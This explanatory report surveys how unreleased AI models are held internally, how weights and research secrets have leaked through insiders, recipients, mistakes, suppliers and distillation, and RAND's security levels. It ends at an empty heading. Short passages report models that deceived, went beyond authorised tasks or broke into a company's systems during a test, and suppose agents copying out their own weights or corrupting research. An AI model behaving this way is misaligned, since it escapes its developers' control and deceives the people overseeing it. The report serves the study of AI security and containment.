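# Containment and staged release of powerful AI systems developed in secret

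## What is kept secret in AI development, and what can go wrong before release?

A company that trains a powerful AI model often has it for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. During that time, employees test the model, correct it and start using it. Outsiders may not know what it can do, and sometimes don't know it exists. A secret project, in this sense, is any AI development where only the developer and those it chooses to tell know the capabilities, the methods or that the work is happening.

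Before release, the model or the methods behind it can get out, and then nobody can reliably get them back. An unintended fault can also harm people far from the laboratory, because the laboratory's computers are connected to everyone else's.

### What a developer holds, and how a model reaches the public

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make its predictions more accurate. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that earned a reward more likely. Engineers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Anyone with a checkpoint and enough suitable chips can run that version of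 the model, and the developer cannot monitor that copy or switch it off.

Developers also keep algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods, code and know-how that make training cheaper or models better. A person can memorize a fair number of these and take them to another developer. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will soon be out of date. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a list of what OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to open to four outside assessors. The list, which serves as an inventory of what a laboratory holds, covers checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation.

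A bare model only turns input into output. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and lets it take many steps by itself using tools, which are programs that let it run commands, browse the web, edit files or send messages. What an agent can damage depends heavily on its permissions. The fullest early treatment of this is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It sorts permissions into access, write and execute. An agent that reviews a company's code needs access to that code, possibly including the parts that monitor the agent. With write permission it can draft the training code for its successor, and with execute permission it can also put that code into use, perhaps faster than any engineer can check it.

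OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments meant to stop its actions from affecting anything else. Internal deployment means using the model for real work inside the organisation; Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to its developer. External deployment is usually called release. The weights usually stay on the company's servers and customers send requests to the model, though some developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

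At the middle step, OpenAI employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the OpenAI post by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company then relies more on live monitoring, safeguards built into its systems, and alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intended. The model therefore gains most of its connections before the public sees it.

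### Three kinds of secret project

The secret is usually a company's unreleased model. Such models are fairly well documented in public, because many employees know about and use them and companies often describe them later. Stix and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own statements, note that the company used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

A company could also hide a research programme from most of its own staff, so that the average employee knows no more about it than the public does. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies grant access to powerful internal systems in tiers, according to need and perhaps security clearance. This is a sensible protection against insiders, but a company could use roughly the same method to hide a project from its staff. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could leak information, but also the number who could notice that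 something is wrong. The recommendation is not evidence that any such hidden programme exists.

Secret development could also happen in a classified state programme. In a note, Stix and colleagues say that companies may merge with future government projects or come under partial state control. They don't examine the consequences, but say that many of the same concerns would remain. Here too, they are discussing a possibility. The scarcity of evidence about hidden corporate or state programmes should not reassure anyone very much, since a programme that stayed secret would leave little evidence.

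### Reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is commercial. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes measurements of training progress as data that laboratories usually guard as trade secrets. OpenAI published some of these measurements in November 2026, and its chief scientist acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

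Stix and colleagues make a stronger commercial argument, one for withholding the model itself as well as information about it. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour. If a model can do part of their work, using it internally speeds up development of the next model, which speeds up the one after. Selling access gives rivals the same help. On this argument, past some point a company earns more by keeping its best model than by licensing it.

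The premise has held up well since 2025. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, a figure that Business Standard repeated that November, and Pachocki says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models. The conclusion has not come true so far. Both companies still sell access to very capable systems, and they need the revenue. The argument depends on whether a head start in research is worth more than that revenue, and nobody outside the companies has the numbers to settle it.

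National security is another motive for secrecy. Stix and colleagues list foreign states among those who might steal a model's weights and training methods. They also cite a comparison with wartime codebreaking, where an advantage lasted only while few people understood it. A government that saw AI this way would want secrecy even without a commercial reason for it.

Developers also withhold models because they consider them dangerous or not well behaved enough. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Internal tests had found that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After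 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

These motives are hard to tell apart from outside. A company that holds back a model for safety can still use it, and so keeps the commercial advantage. Securities law adds another possible reason for secrecy. According to thezvi, Anthropic had just listed its shares, was in a quiet period until 14 December 2026, and could face legal challenges over any new figures it published.

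### How far ahead the unreleased models are

The older evidence is mostly about delays in release. Besides GPT-4, Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's Voice Engine, which was finished in late 2022 and, by their account, made public in early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited. A delay is also weak evidence about capability if the company spends it correcting the same model.

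*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Another idea was to give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, from the same month, also describes this idea.

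Unnamed sources may exaggerate, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter are not a random sample. But some public results can be considered alongside their testimony. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi still calls the Riemann result a "claimed" proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

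Pachocki's essay supplies a number. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token (a word or part of a word), take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens, and lower scores are better. If the logarithms are natural, a model that scores 0.99 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens. OpenAI's test text was a snapshot of company code, on which GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says a model began producing groundbreaking mathematical results at around 0.76.

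In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the published graph as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. That further gap is about the closest thing the public has to a measurement of how far OpenAI's unreleased models are ahead of its released ones. However, it covers only pretraining, and thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score much alike despite almost three years of progress between them, nearly all of which came from later phases of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test used a small amount of text. It seems safe to conclude that the unreleased models are ahead, but the size of their lead is much less certain.

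Internal models may also run with weaker safeguards than released ones. Stix and colleagues thought this plausible in 2025, but said they were speculating. Safeguards often reduce capability, and a company risks less damage to its reputation when only its own staff use a system. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. By 2026 the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2, as thezvi summarises it, describes internal controls similar to the external ones. But Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the OpenAI models that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 had no guardrails. State laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but set no minimum standard for doing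 so.

### Leaks and defects

A leak is any unauthorised passage of weights, code or algorithmic secrets to outsiders. Thieves, employees, mistakes or the model itself can cause one. Tightening security afterwards doesn't remove the copies that already exist, so almost all the useful work against leaks has to happen beforehand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same point about deliberate publication in July 2025, when he delayed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. The Russian outlet Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that he wrote there would be no way to take the model back.

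An engineering defect is a fault in a model, its software or its configuration that nobody intended. Its harm depends on its reach, meaning the outside systems and people that it can affect through existing connections, and on how long it runs before someone stops it. As a rough rule:

harm ≈ harm per affected system per hour × reach × hours until stopped

The rule is an aid to thinking, and nobody has measured its terms for AI incidents in general. If the reach stays fixed, stopping the fault in half the time halves the harm, but if the fault spreads, stopping it quickly matters far more. For example, a fault that starts in one system and doubles the number affected every hour reaches 32 systems after five hours and 1,024 after ten.

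In an interview with Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared harm from an internal model to an aeroplane on a test flight crashing into people who aren't on board. Some defects would be much harder to notice. A model that helps to build its successor could corrupt experimental results or hide inconvenient ones, and the fault might then remain after that model is replaced.

Each danger can also lead to the other. A faulty agent with access to its own weights could copy them to an outside server. If someone steals the weights, a defect that the developer had learned to contain is no longer contained, because the thief has the model without the developer's monitoring.

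Developers have four main measures against these dangers. Security measures limit who and what can reach the weights, code and secrets. Sandboxing restricts what a running model can access. Testing checks for dangerous abilities and faulty behaviour before the model gets wider access. The results can support a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity with a given model is acceptably safe. Staged release widens access in steps, each conditional on the results of the previous one.

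| Measure | Effect on a leak | Effect on a defect | Where in the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Makes theft and copying harder | Limits who can alter the system | From the first checkpoint onwards |
| Sandboxing | Blocks egress (data leaving the protected network) by the model | Cuts its reach | Mainly training and testing; looser in internal deployment |
| Testing | Can reveal a model's attempts to get out; does not stop a thief | Finds faults while reach is small | During training and before each widening of access |
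| Staged release | Keeps weights with the developer, unless a stage publishes them | Limits reach and leaves time to stop | From first internal users to the public |

This arrangement is hardest to maintain during internal deployment. The company has to loosen the sandbox for the model to do useful work, and the users are trusted colleagues, so it is tempting to treat this step as less than a release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

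## How have model weights, code and research secrets leaked so far?

Most publicly known leaks began with someone who had permission to see at least part of what got out. An engineer copied designs he used in his job, and people with approved copies of a model passed the weights on. In other cases, a company published something by accident or relied on a supplier whose security had failed. Few of the known cases involve outside hackers, although that may only mean they are harder to catch.

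### An insider at Google

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's, because it went through a full criminal trial. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers, the data centres where thousands of chips train a model together. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Prosecutors said the files included designs for Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The charges did not concern model weights, but the files contained algorithmic secrets.

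Google restricted the designs to employees whose jobs required them, logged file transfers, and used software and analysts to look for suspicious patterns, such as a login from one place and a badge scan in another. It also limited network access for staff travelling in China. These measures did not stop Ding in 2022. His job gave him access to the files, and he changed their form before they left the network, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection.

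Google caught Ding because he uploaded more files to a second account on 2 December 2023, while in China, and this time it noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy, but he did not mention the earlier files. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up called Zhisuan. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of them made 19 months earlier. Investigators also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was abroad.

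The FBI searched the former Google engineer's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and found the files in his cloud account a week later. The authorities recovered the copies they knew about, but he had also downloaded the material to a personal computer in December 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, and nobody can prove that no further copy exists. The size of the theft has been reported in different units at different times. The department's announcement of the verdict gives more than 2,000 pages, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 files at trial.

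In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August and let the others stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He found too little evidence that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The most direct evidence in the indictment, a presentation citing Chinese national policy and an application to a state-backed talent programme, dates from November and December 2023, at least six months after the main uploads ended.

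On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each count. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which Mint reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, as $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). One of the four, the start-up funding programme MiraclePlus, denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but prosecutors had described a signed agreement giving a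 MiraclePlus affiliate seven per cent of the company. China's commerce ministry says the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

Ding told investors that he could copy and improve on Google's system, but the theft seems to have done him little good. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer telling the jury that he had "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", and his defence later called his start-up, Zhisuan, defunct. This doesn't show whether anyone else has the stolen designs.

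### Approved recipients

The two best-known leaks of actual weights came from people whom a developer had trusted with a copy.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, a public internet forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded and shared them, and hobbyists were soon running modified versions on their own computers. That summer Meta released a successor, Llama 2, with weights that almost anyone could download.

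A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024. An anonymous user posted it under the name "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and people who tried it noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's own. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer work out which recipient leaked a model but cannot undo the leak. Mensch did not seriously try to get the copy back, and suggested that the person who posted it might credit Mistral.

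Neither leak did much visible damage. LLaMA was behind the best models of its day, and Mistral's model was already old. But the same thing could happen to a much more dangerous model, and the risk rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *q* of passing the weights on, then

probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each recipient has a one per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 63 per cent with a hundred. Real recipients are not independent or equally trustworthy, and nobody knows the actual chance for each. Still, a developer that gives weights to a hundred groups needs every one of them to be very reliable.

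### Publishing mistakes

A company can also leak its own material. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and edit software on a user's computer. Anthropic had accidentally included a debugging file from which anyone could recover the tool's source code, roughly half a million lines. An outsider noticed within hours and said so publicly. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said it had not exposed customer data or credentials.

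Anthropic sent copyright notices to GitHub, which removed thousands of projects, at first including some unrelated to the leak. Other copies and rewritten versions of the code stayed online. Competitors got the software around the model and signs of features that Anthropic had not announced. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so nobody could use the code to run Claude independently.

A mistake can reveal that a secret model exists. Fortune reported on Anthropic's model Mythos before the company had announced it, because a security lapse had left details of the model in a publicly readable database. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions this lapse in its account of a later incident involving the model.

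### A supplier's access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and limited access to about 40 companies so they could repair their systems first. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord also gained access. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, writes that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located.

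The guess relied on an earlier leak. Hackers had broken into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, after others had compromised an open-source tool that Mercor used. They took about four terabytes of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The Discord group learned from that data how Anthropic had named its earlier models and where it had placed them. Anthropic's restricted model was therefore exposed partly through a weakness in a tool its supplier used, which Anthropic could not easily inspect.

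Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group copied the weights. They used the model through someone else's access, and Bloomberg reported that they avoided using it for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware mentions simple tasks such as making websites, chosen so that Anthropic would not notice. The case is less serious than a theft of weights because a developer can cut off access to its own servers, but the group still had access when Bloomberg published the story about two weeks later. Anthropic said then that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the problem from outside.

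The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* notes that the full scope was still unclear and that nobody had publicly identified the contractor.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez, "It was bound to happen." Forty companies probably meant thousands of individual users, so his argument was roughly that of the formula above. He also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. The group got in with a contractor's access and a lucky guess, which shows that the barrier was lower than Anthropic intended. That is a reason to worry about more capable intruders, but it isn't evidence that any of them got in.

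### An intruder at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. According to its sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

Discussions like these can still be valuable. Much of what a laboratory knows is which expensive ideas have already failed, and an employee can reveal that in a sentence. A leaked conversation is even harder to take back than a leaked file, because nobody can make a reader forget it.

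OpenAI's executives told their staff about the breach in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that no customer or partner information had been stolen, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, later sent the board a memo arguing that it was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security. The public did not learn of the breach for more than a year and had no way to judge which account was right.

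### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a more capable model, collects the answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. In the simplest version, training raises the probability that the student assigns to those answers. The developer still has to build a student capable of learning from the answers, and the student learns mainly about the kinds of questions the developer asked.

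The most useful answers for training a student model include the chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before its result. The student can then learn the intermediate steps too. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such reasoning between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

Distillation is a normal technique, which companies also use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The objection is to distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that the firms have drawn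 billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and sent requests through resellers that hid where they came from.

The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. Anthropic published its documentation for Fable 5 in June 2026, so if the agencies are right, a competitor was using that model's answers within about three months.

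The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but the published volume of data can't establish that. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. But a small amount of good data can matter a great deal in the later phases of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools, so a few billion tokens could still be very important.

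Some details in the warning are odd. The agencies date DeepSeek's R1 to early 2025, but list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated under similar names, but they date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. The central accusation rests on several companies and many models, so these slips don't refute it, but they are a reason not to treat every entry in the lists as established. The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data. DeepSeek's own technical report also excluded earlier research and experiments from that figure.

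American companies can look for accounts that run day and night, or new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists these signs and possible responses. A provider might give a suspected distiller shorter reasoning or switch it to a weaker model without notice. That makes later answers less useful to copy but doesn't affect those already collected. It could also be unfair to an honest heavy user, who would pay for one model and receive another with no way to find out. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* also reports a recommendation that companies share information, since a campaign spread over several providers may look ordinary to each of them.

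Distillation requires a model's outputs, so a competitor can't distill a model it can't query. This gives a company that fears being copied another commercial reason to keep its best model internal. Unauthorised access like the Discord group's access to Mythos would remove that protection, at least until the developer noticed.

### What the public record can show

| Case | Route | What got out | How it came to light | Could anyone recall it? |
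|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI supercomputer designs, 2022–2023 | Insider | More than 1,000 confidential files | Google noticed a later upload, then searched old logs | The FBI recovered known copies |
| OpenAI's internal discussions, early 2023 | Intruder | Details of new technology | OpenAI told staff in April 2023; the press reported it in July 2024 | No |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved recipient | Weights | Someone posted a public link | No |
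| Mistral's test model, January 2024 | Customer's employee | Weights of an older model | Users recognised it after someone posted it | No |
| Distillation of US models, since late 2024 | Accounts, often disguised | Billions of tokens of answers | Three US agencies issued a public warning in September 2026 | No |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Publishing mistake | Source code of a tool | An outsider noticed within hours | Only some copies |
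| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Supplier | Use of the model | Bloomberg reported it | Access yes, outputs no |

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time whose developer keeps the weights private. Few such thefts are publicly known, but that is little reassurance. In late September 2026, Reuters noted how few are known when it reported on letters from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat.

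The known cases are a biased sample. People found out about LLaMA and the Mistral model because the leakers wanted an audience. Google caught Ding after he uploaded files again, when its records had held evidence of his first uploads for over a year. A competent thief working for a state would have no reason to publish anything, and might need to take the weights only once. The victim may also stay quiet. OpenAI knew about its intruder and decided not to tell the public, and a company whose weights had been stolen would have more to lose by admitting it.

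A theft becomes public only if the victim detects it and somebody discloses it. If *k* thefts have happened and each independently has a probability *p* of becoming public, the chance that the public hears of none is (1 − *p*)^*k*. For five thefts, that chance is only about 3 per cent if half of all thefts become public, which would make silence quite reassuring, but it rises to about a third if only one in five does. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for thefts by a capable state, but the delays in the cases above suggest that it isn't close to one.

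The distillation campaigns offer a little evidence in the other direction. A company that held the weights of Claude or GPT could generate as many answers as it liked on its own chips, without buying subscriptions in bulk, disguising its location or opening new accounts when a provider closed the old ones. If the agencies' account is broadly right, the six firms probably did not have the weights of the models they were querying, or at least not of the newest ones. However, the companies would behave the same way if their country's intelligence service held stolen weights and did not share them.

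The known cases are better evidence of how secrets leak than of how often they do. Permission to see or use something has repeatedly been enough for a leak, and a supplier can undo a developer's precautions. But the cases don't show how often methods that leave no public trace have worked. RAND, an American research organisation, has catalogued dozens of ways to steal weights, most of which do not appear in any known case.

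## What would it take to keep weights and code from being stolen?

The usual scale for rating protection against this kind of theft comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It asked them how someone might steal a model's weights, who could do it and what would stop them. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a more capable class of attacker.

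### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are more or less ordinary hacking. A thief might run unauthorised code on a company's machines, use an employee's stolen password, break the system that checks passwords, or get around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. A fifth category covers methods specific to AI, such as distillation. The remaining four are eavesdropping on networks and hardware, entering buildings, tampering with suppliers' products, and recruiting or pressuring people.

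The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Bribery scores 1 for a lone hacker, 4 for the class that includes large criminal groups, and 5 for the most capable states. Nobody has measured these frequencies, and RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of expert opinion. Opinions differed much more about states than about weaker attackers.

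A thief needs only one route to work, so the risk of theft grows with the number of routes, as it does with the number of people who receive a copy. In a hypothetical case with nine independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 61 per cent. Closing one route completely only lowers this to about 57 per cent. This illustrates why RAND advises companies to put all the measures at one security level properly in place before spending heavily on the next.

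### The five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second check besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tests by outside specialists, a response team on call |
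| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | Few copies, narrow interfaces, approval by two people, vetting |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation or special sealed devices, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

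Each level includes everything below it. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist largely of good standard practice. But SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level and most of the known leaks began with someone who had authorized access.

From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It suggests two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers are independent and an attacker has an even chance of defeating each one, the chance of defeating all of them is 25 per cent with two layers, about 6 per cent with four and 0.4 per cent with eight. Independence is hard to achieve in practice. Two layers may fail together if they run on the same supplier's software or if the same administrator controls both.

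At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At SL4, it should have about 100 people, including at least ten with practical experience of state hacking operations, and it should have the authority to overrule product managers and executives.

### Where developers say they stand

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. These were aimed mainly at capable attackers outside governments. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3. It differs from RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders with standing access to the systems that handle weights, because Anthropic's policy at the time did not aim to stop those insiders.

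Google DeepMind used RAND's scale more directly. Its February 2025 safety framework recommended a security level for each dangerous ability a model might have, rising to roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of AI research teams. These recommendations are targets, and outsiders can't learn from them what security the company has built.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report that extends the scale from weights to algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest that most frontier developers might already follow the practices of the lower levels. They did not audit any developers. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's statements predate the much more capable models of 2026, so they provide little evidence of whether security has kept up with the value of what it protects.

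### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

A developer usually has several copies of a model, for training, research and the public service, and must guard each one. At SL2 the developer keeps weights on servers and searches its network for stray copies. At SL3 a central team controls a small number of storage locations, and researchers can't make copies themselves. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights and having several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy in advance.

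The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have any access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests easing the conflict by letting people use a model without being able to read the file that holds its weights.

Letting customers use a model without giving them its weights is fairly simple, because they send and receive text. Researchers who train the model further need more access, so RAND proposes giving them two functions, neither of which returns the weights. One runs inputs forwards through the model and returns the results from its last layer. The other takes a correction signal at the last layer, runs it backwards through the model and returns the corresponding signal at the input.

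The functions need careful review because even one that seems harmless can expose all the weights. A function that reports a single weight would be enough if someone called it a trillion times. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work internally fail RAND's test because they give users full access to the weights. Researchers who need such tools have two options, both slower than working at a desk. They could use a computer without network connections in a sealed room, or run whatever code they like on a machine that can send out only a little data.

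Even a text-only interface may leak information about a model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) mentions that researchers extracted part of an OpenAI model by querying it. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told the magazine that after decades of trial and error in cryptography, engineers know that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. He knew of no equally reliable protection for the weights of a model connected to the internet. The article also describes distillation as a partial reconstruction of weights, which is misleading because the student model has different weights.

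### Two signatures and vetted staff

If one engineer can change the code that guards the weights, anyone who bribes that engineer or takes over their laptop can change it too. RAND therefore recommends that at least two people approve each change from SL3 onwards. Exceptions can undermine this rule, because many software systems have a feature for forcing through urgent changes, and an attacker would look for it.

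At SL4 the company also waits, for example 24 hours, before approving a proposed change. Otherwise an intruder who controlled two employees' computers could propose a change overnight from one and approve it from the other. At SL5 nobody can work with the system unless another trusted person is present. According to AI Frontiers, the National Security Agency introduced a similar two-person rule for sensitive data after Edward Snowden's leaks and began to treat every employee as a possible risk.

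Vetting is meant to find people who might agree to a theft, and monitoring is meant to detect attempts. At SL3 the company checks the background of every employee, and screens those with access to weights or sensitive systems every six months. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases that led to a conviction, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a reason to make reporting easy, though in most cases there was no such warning. For staff with direct access to weights at SL4, RAND's model is the US government's programme for people who work with nuclear weapons.

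AI Frontiers points out that this could make it harder for laboratories to hire and keep talent. A government background check can take months or years. By one count, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might never pass. The policy researcher Dean Ball expected that engineers asked to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Nevo replied that SL5 would apply only to small groups working directly with the most sensitive models, and that most work in a laboratory doesn't require reading the full weights. His reply is convincing for weights but less so for research methods, which far more employees need to know.

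### Chips that keep the key

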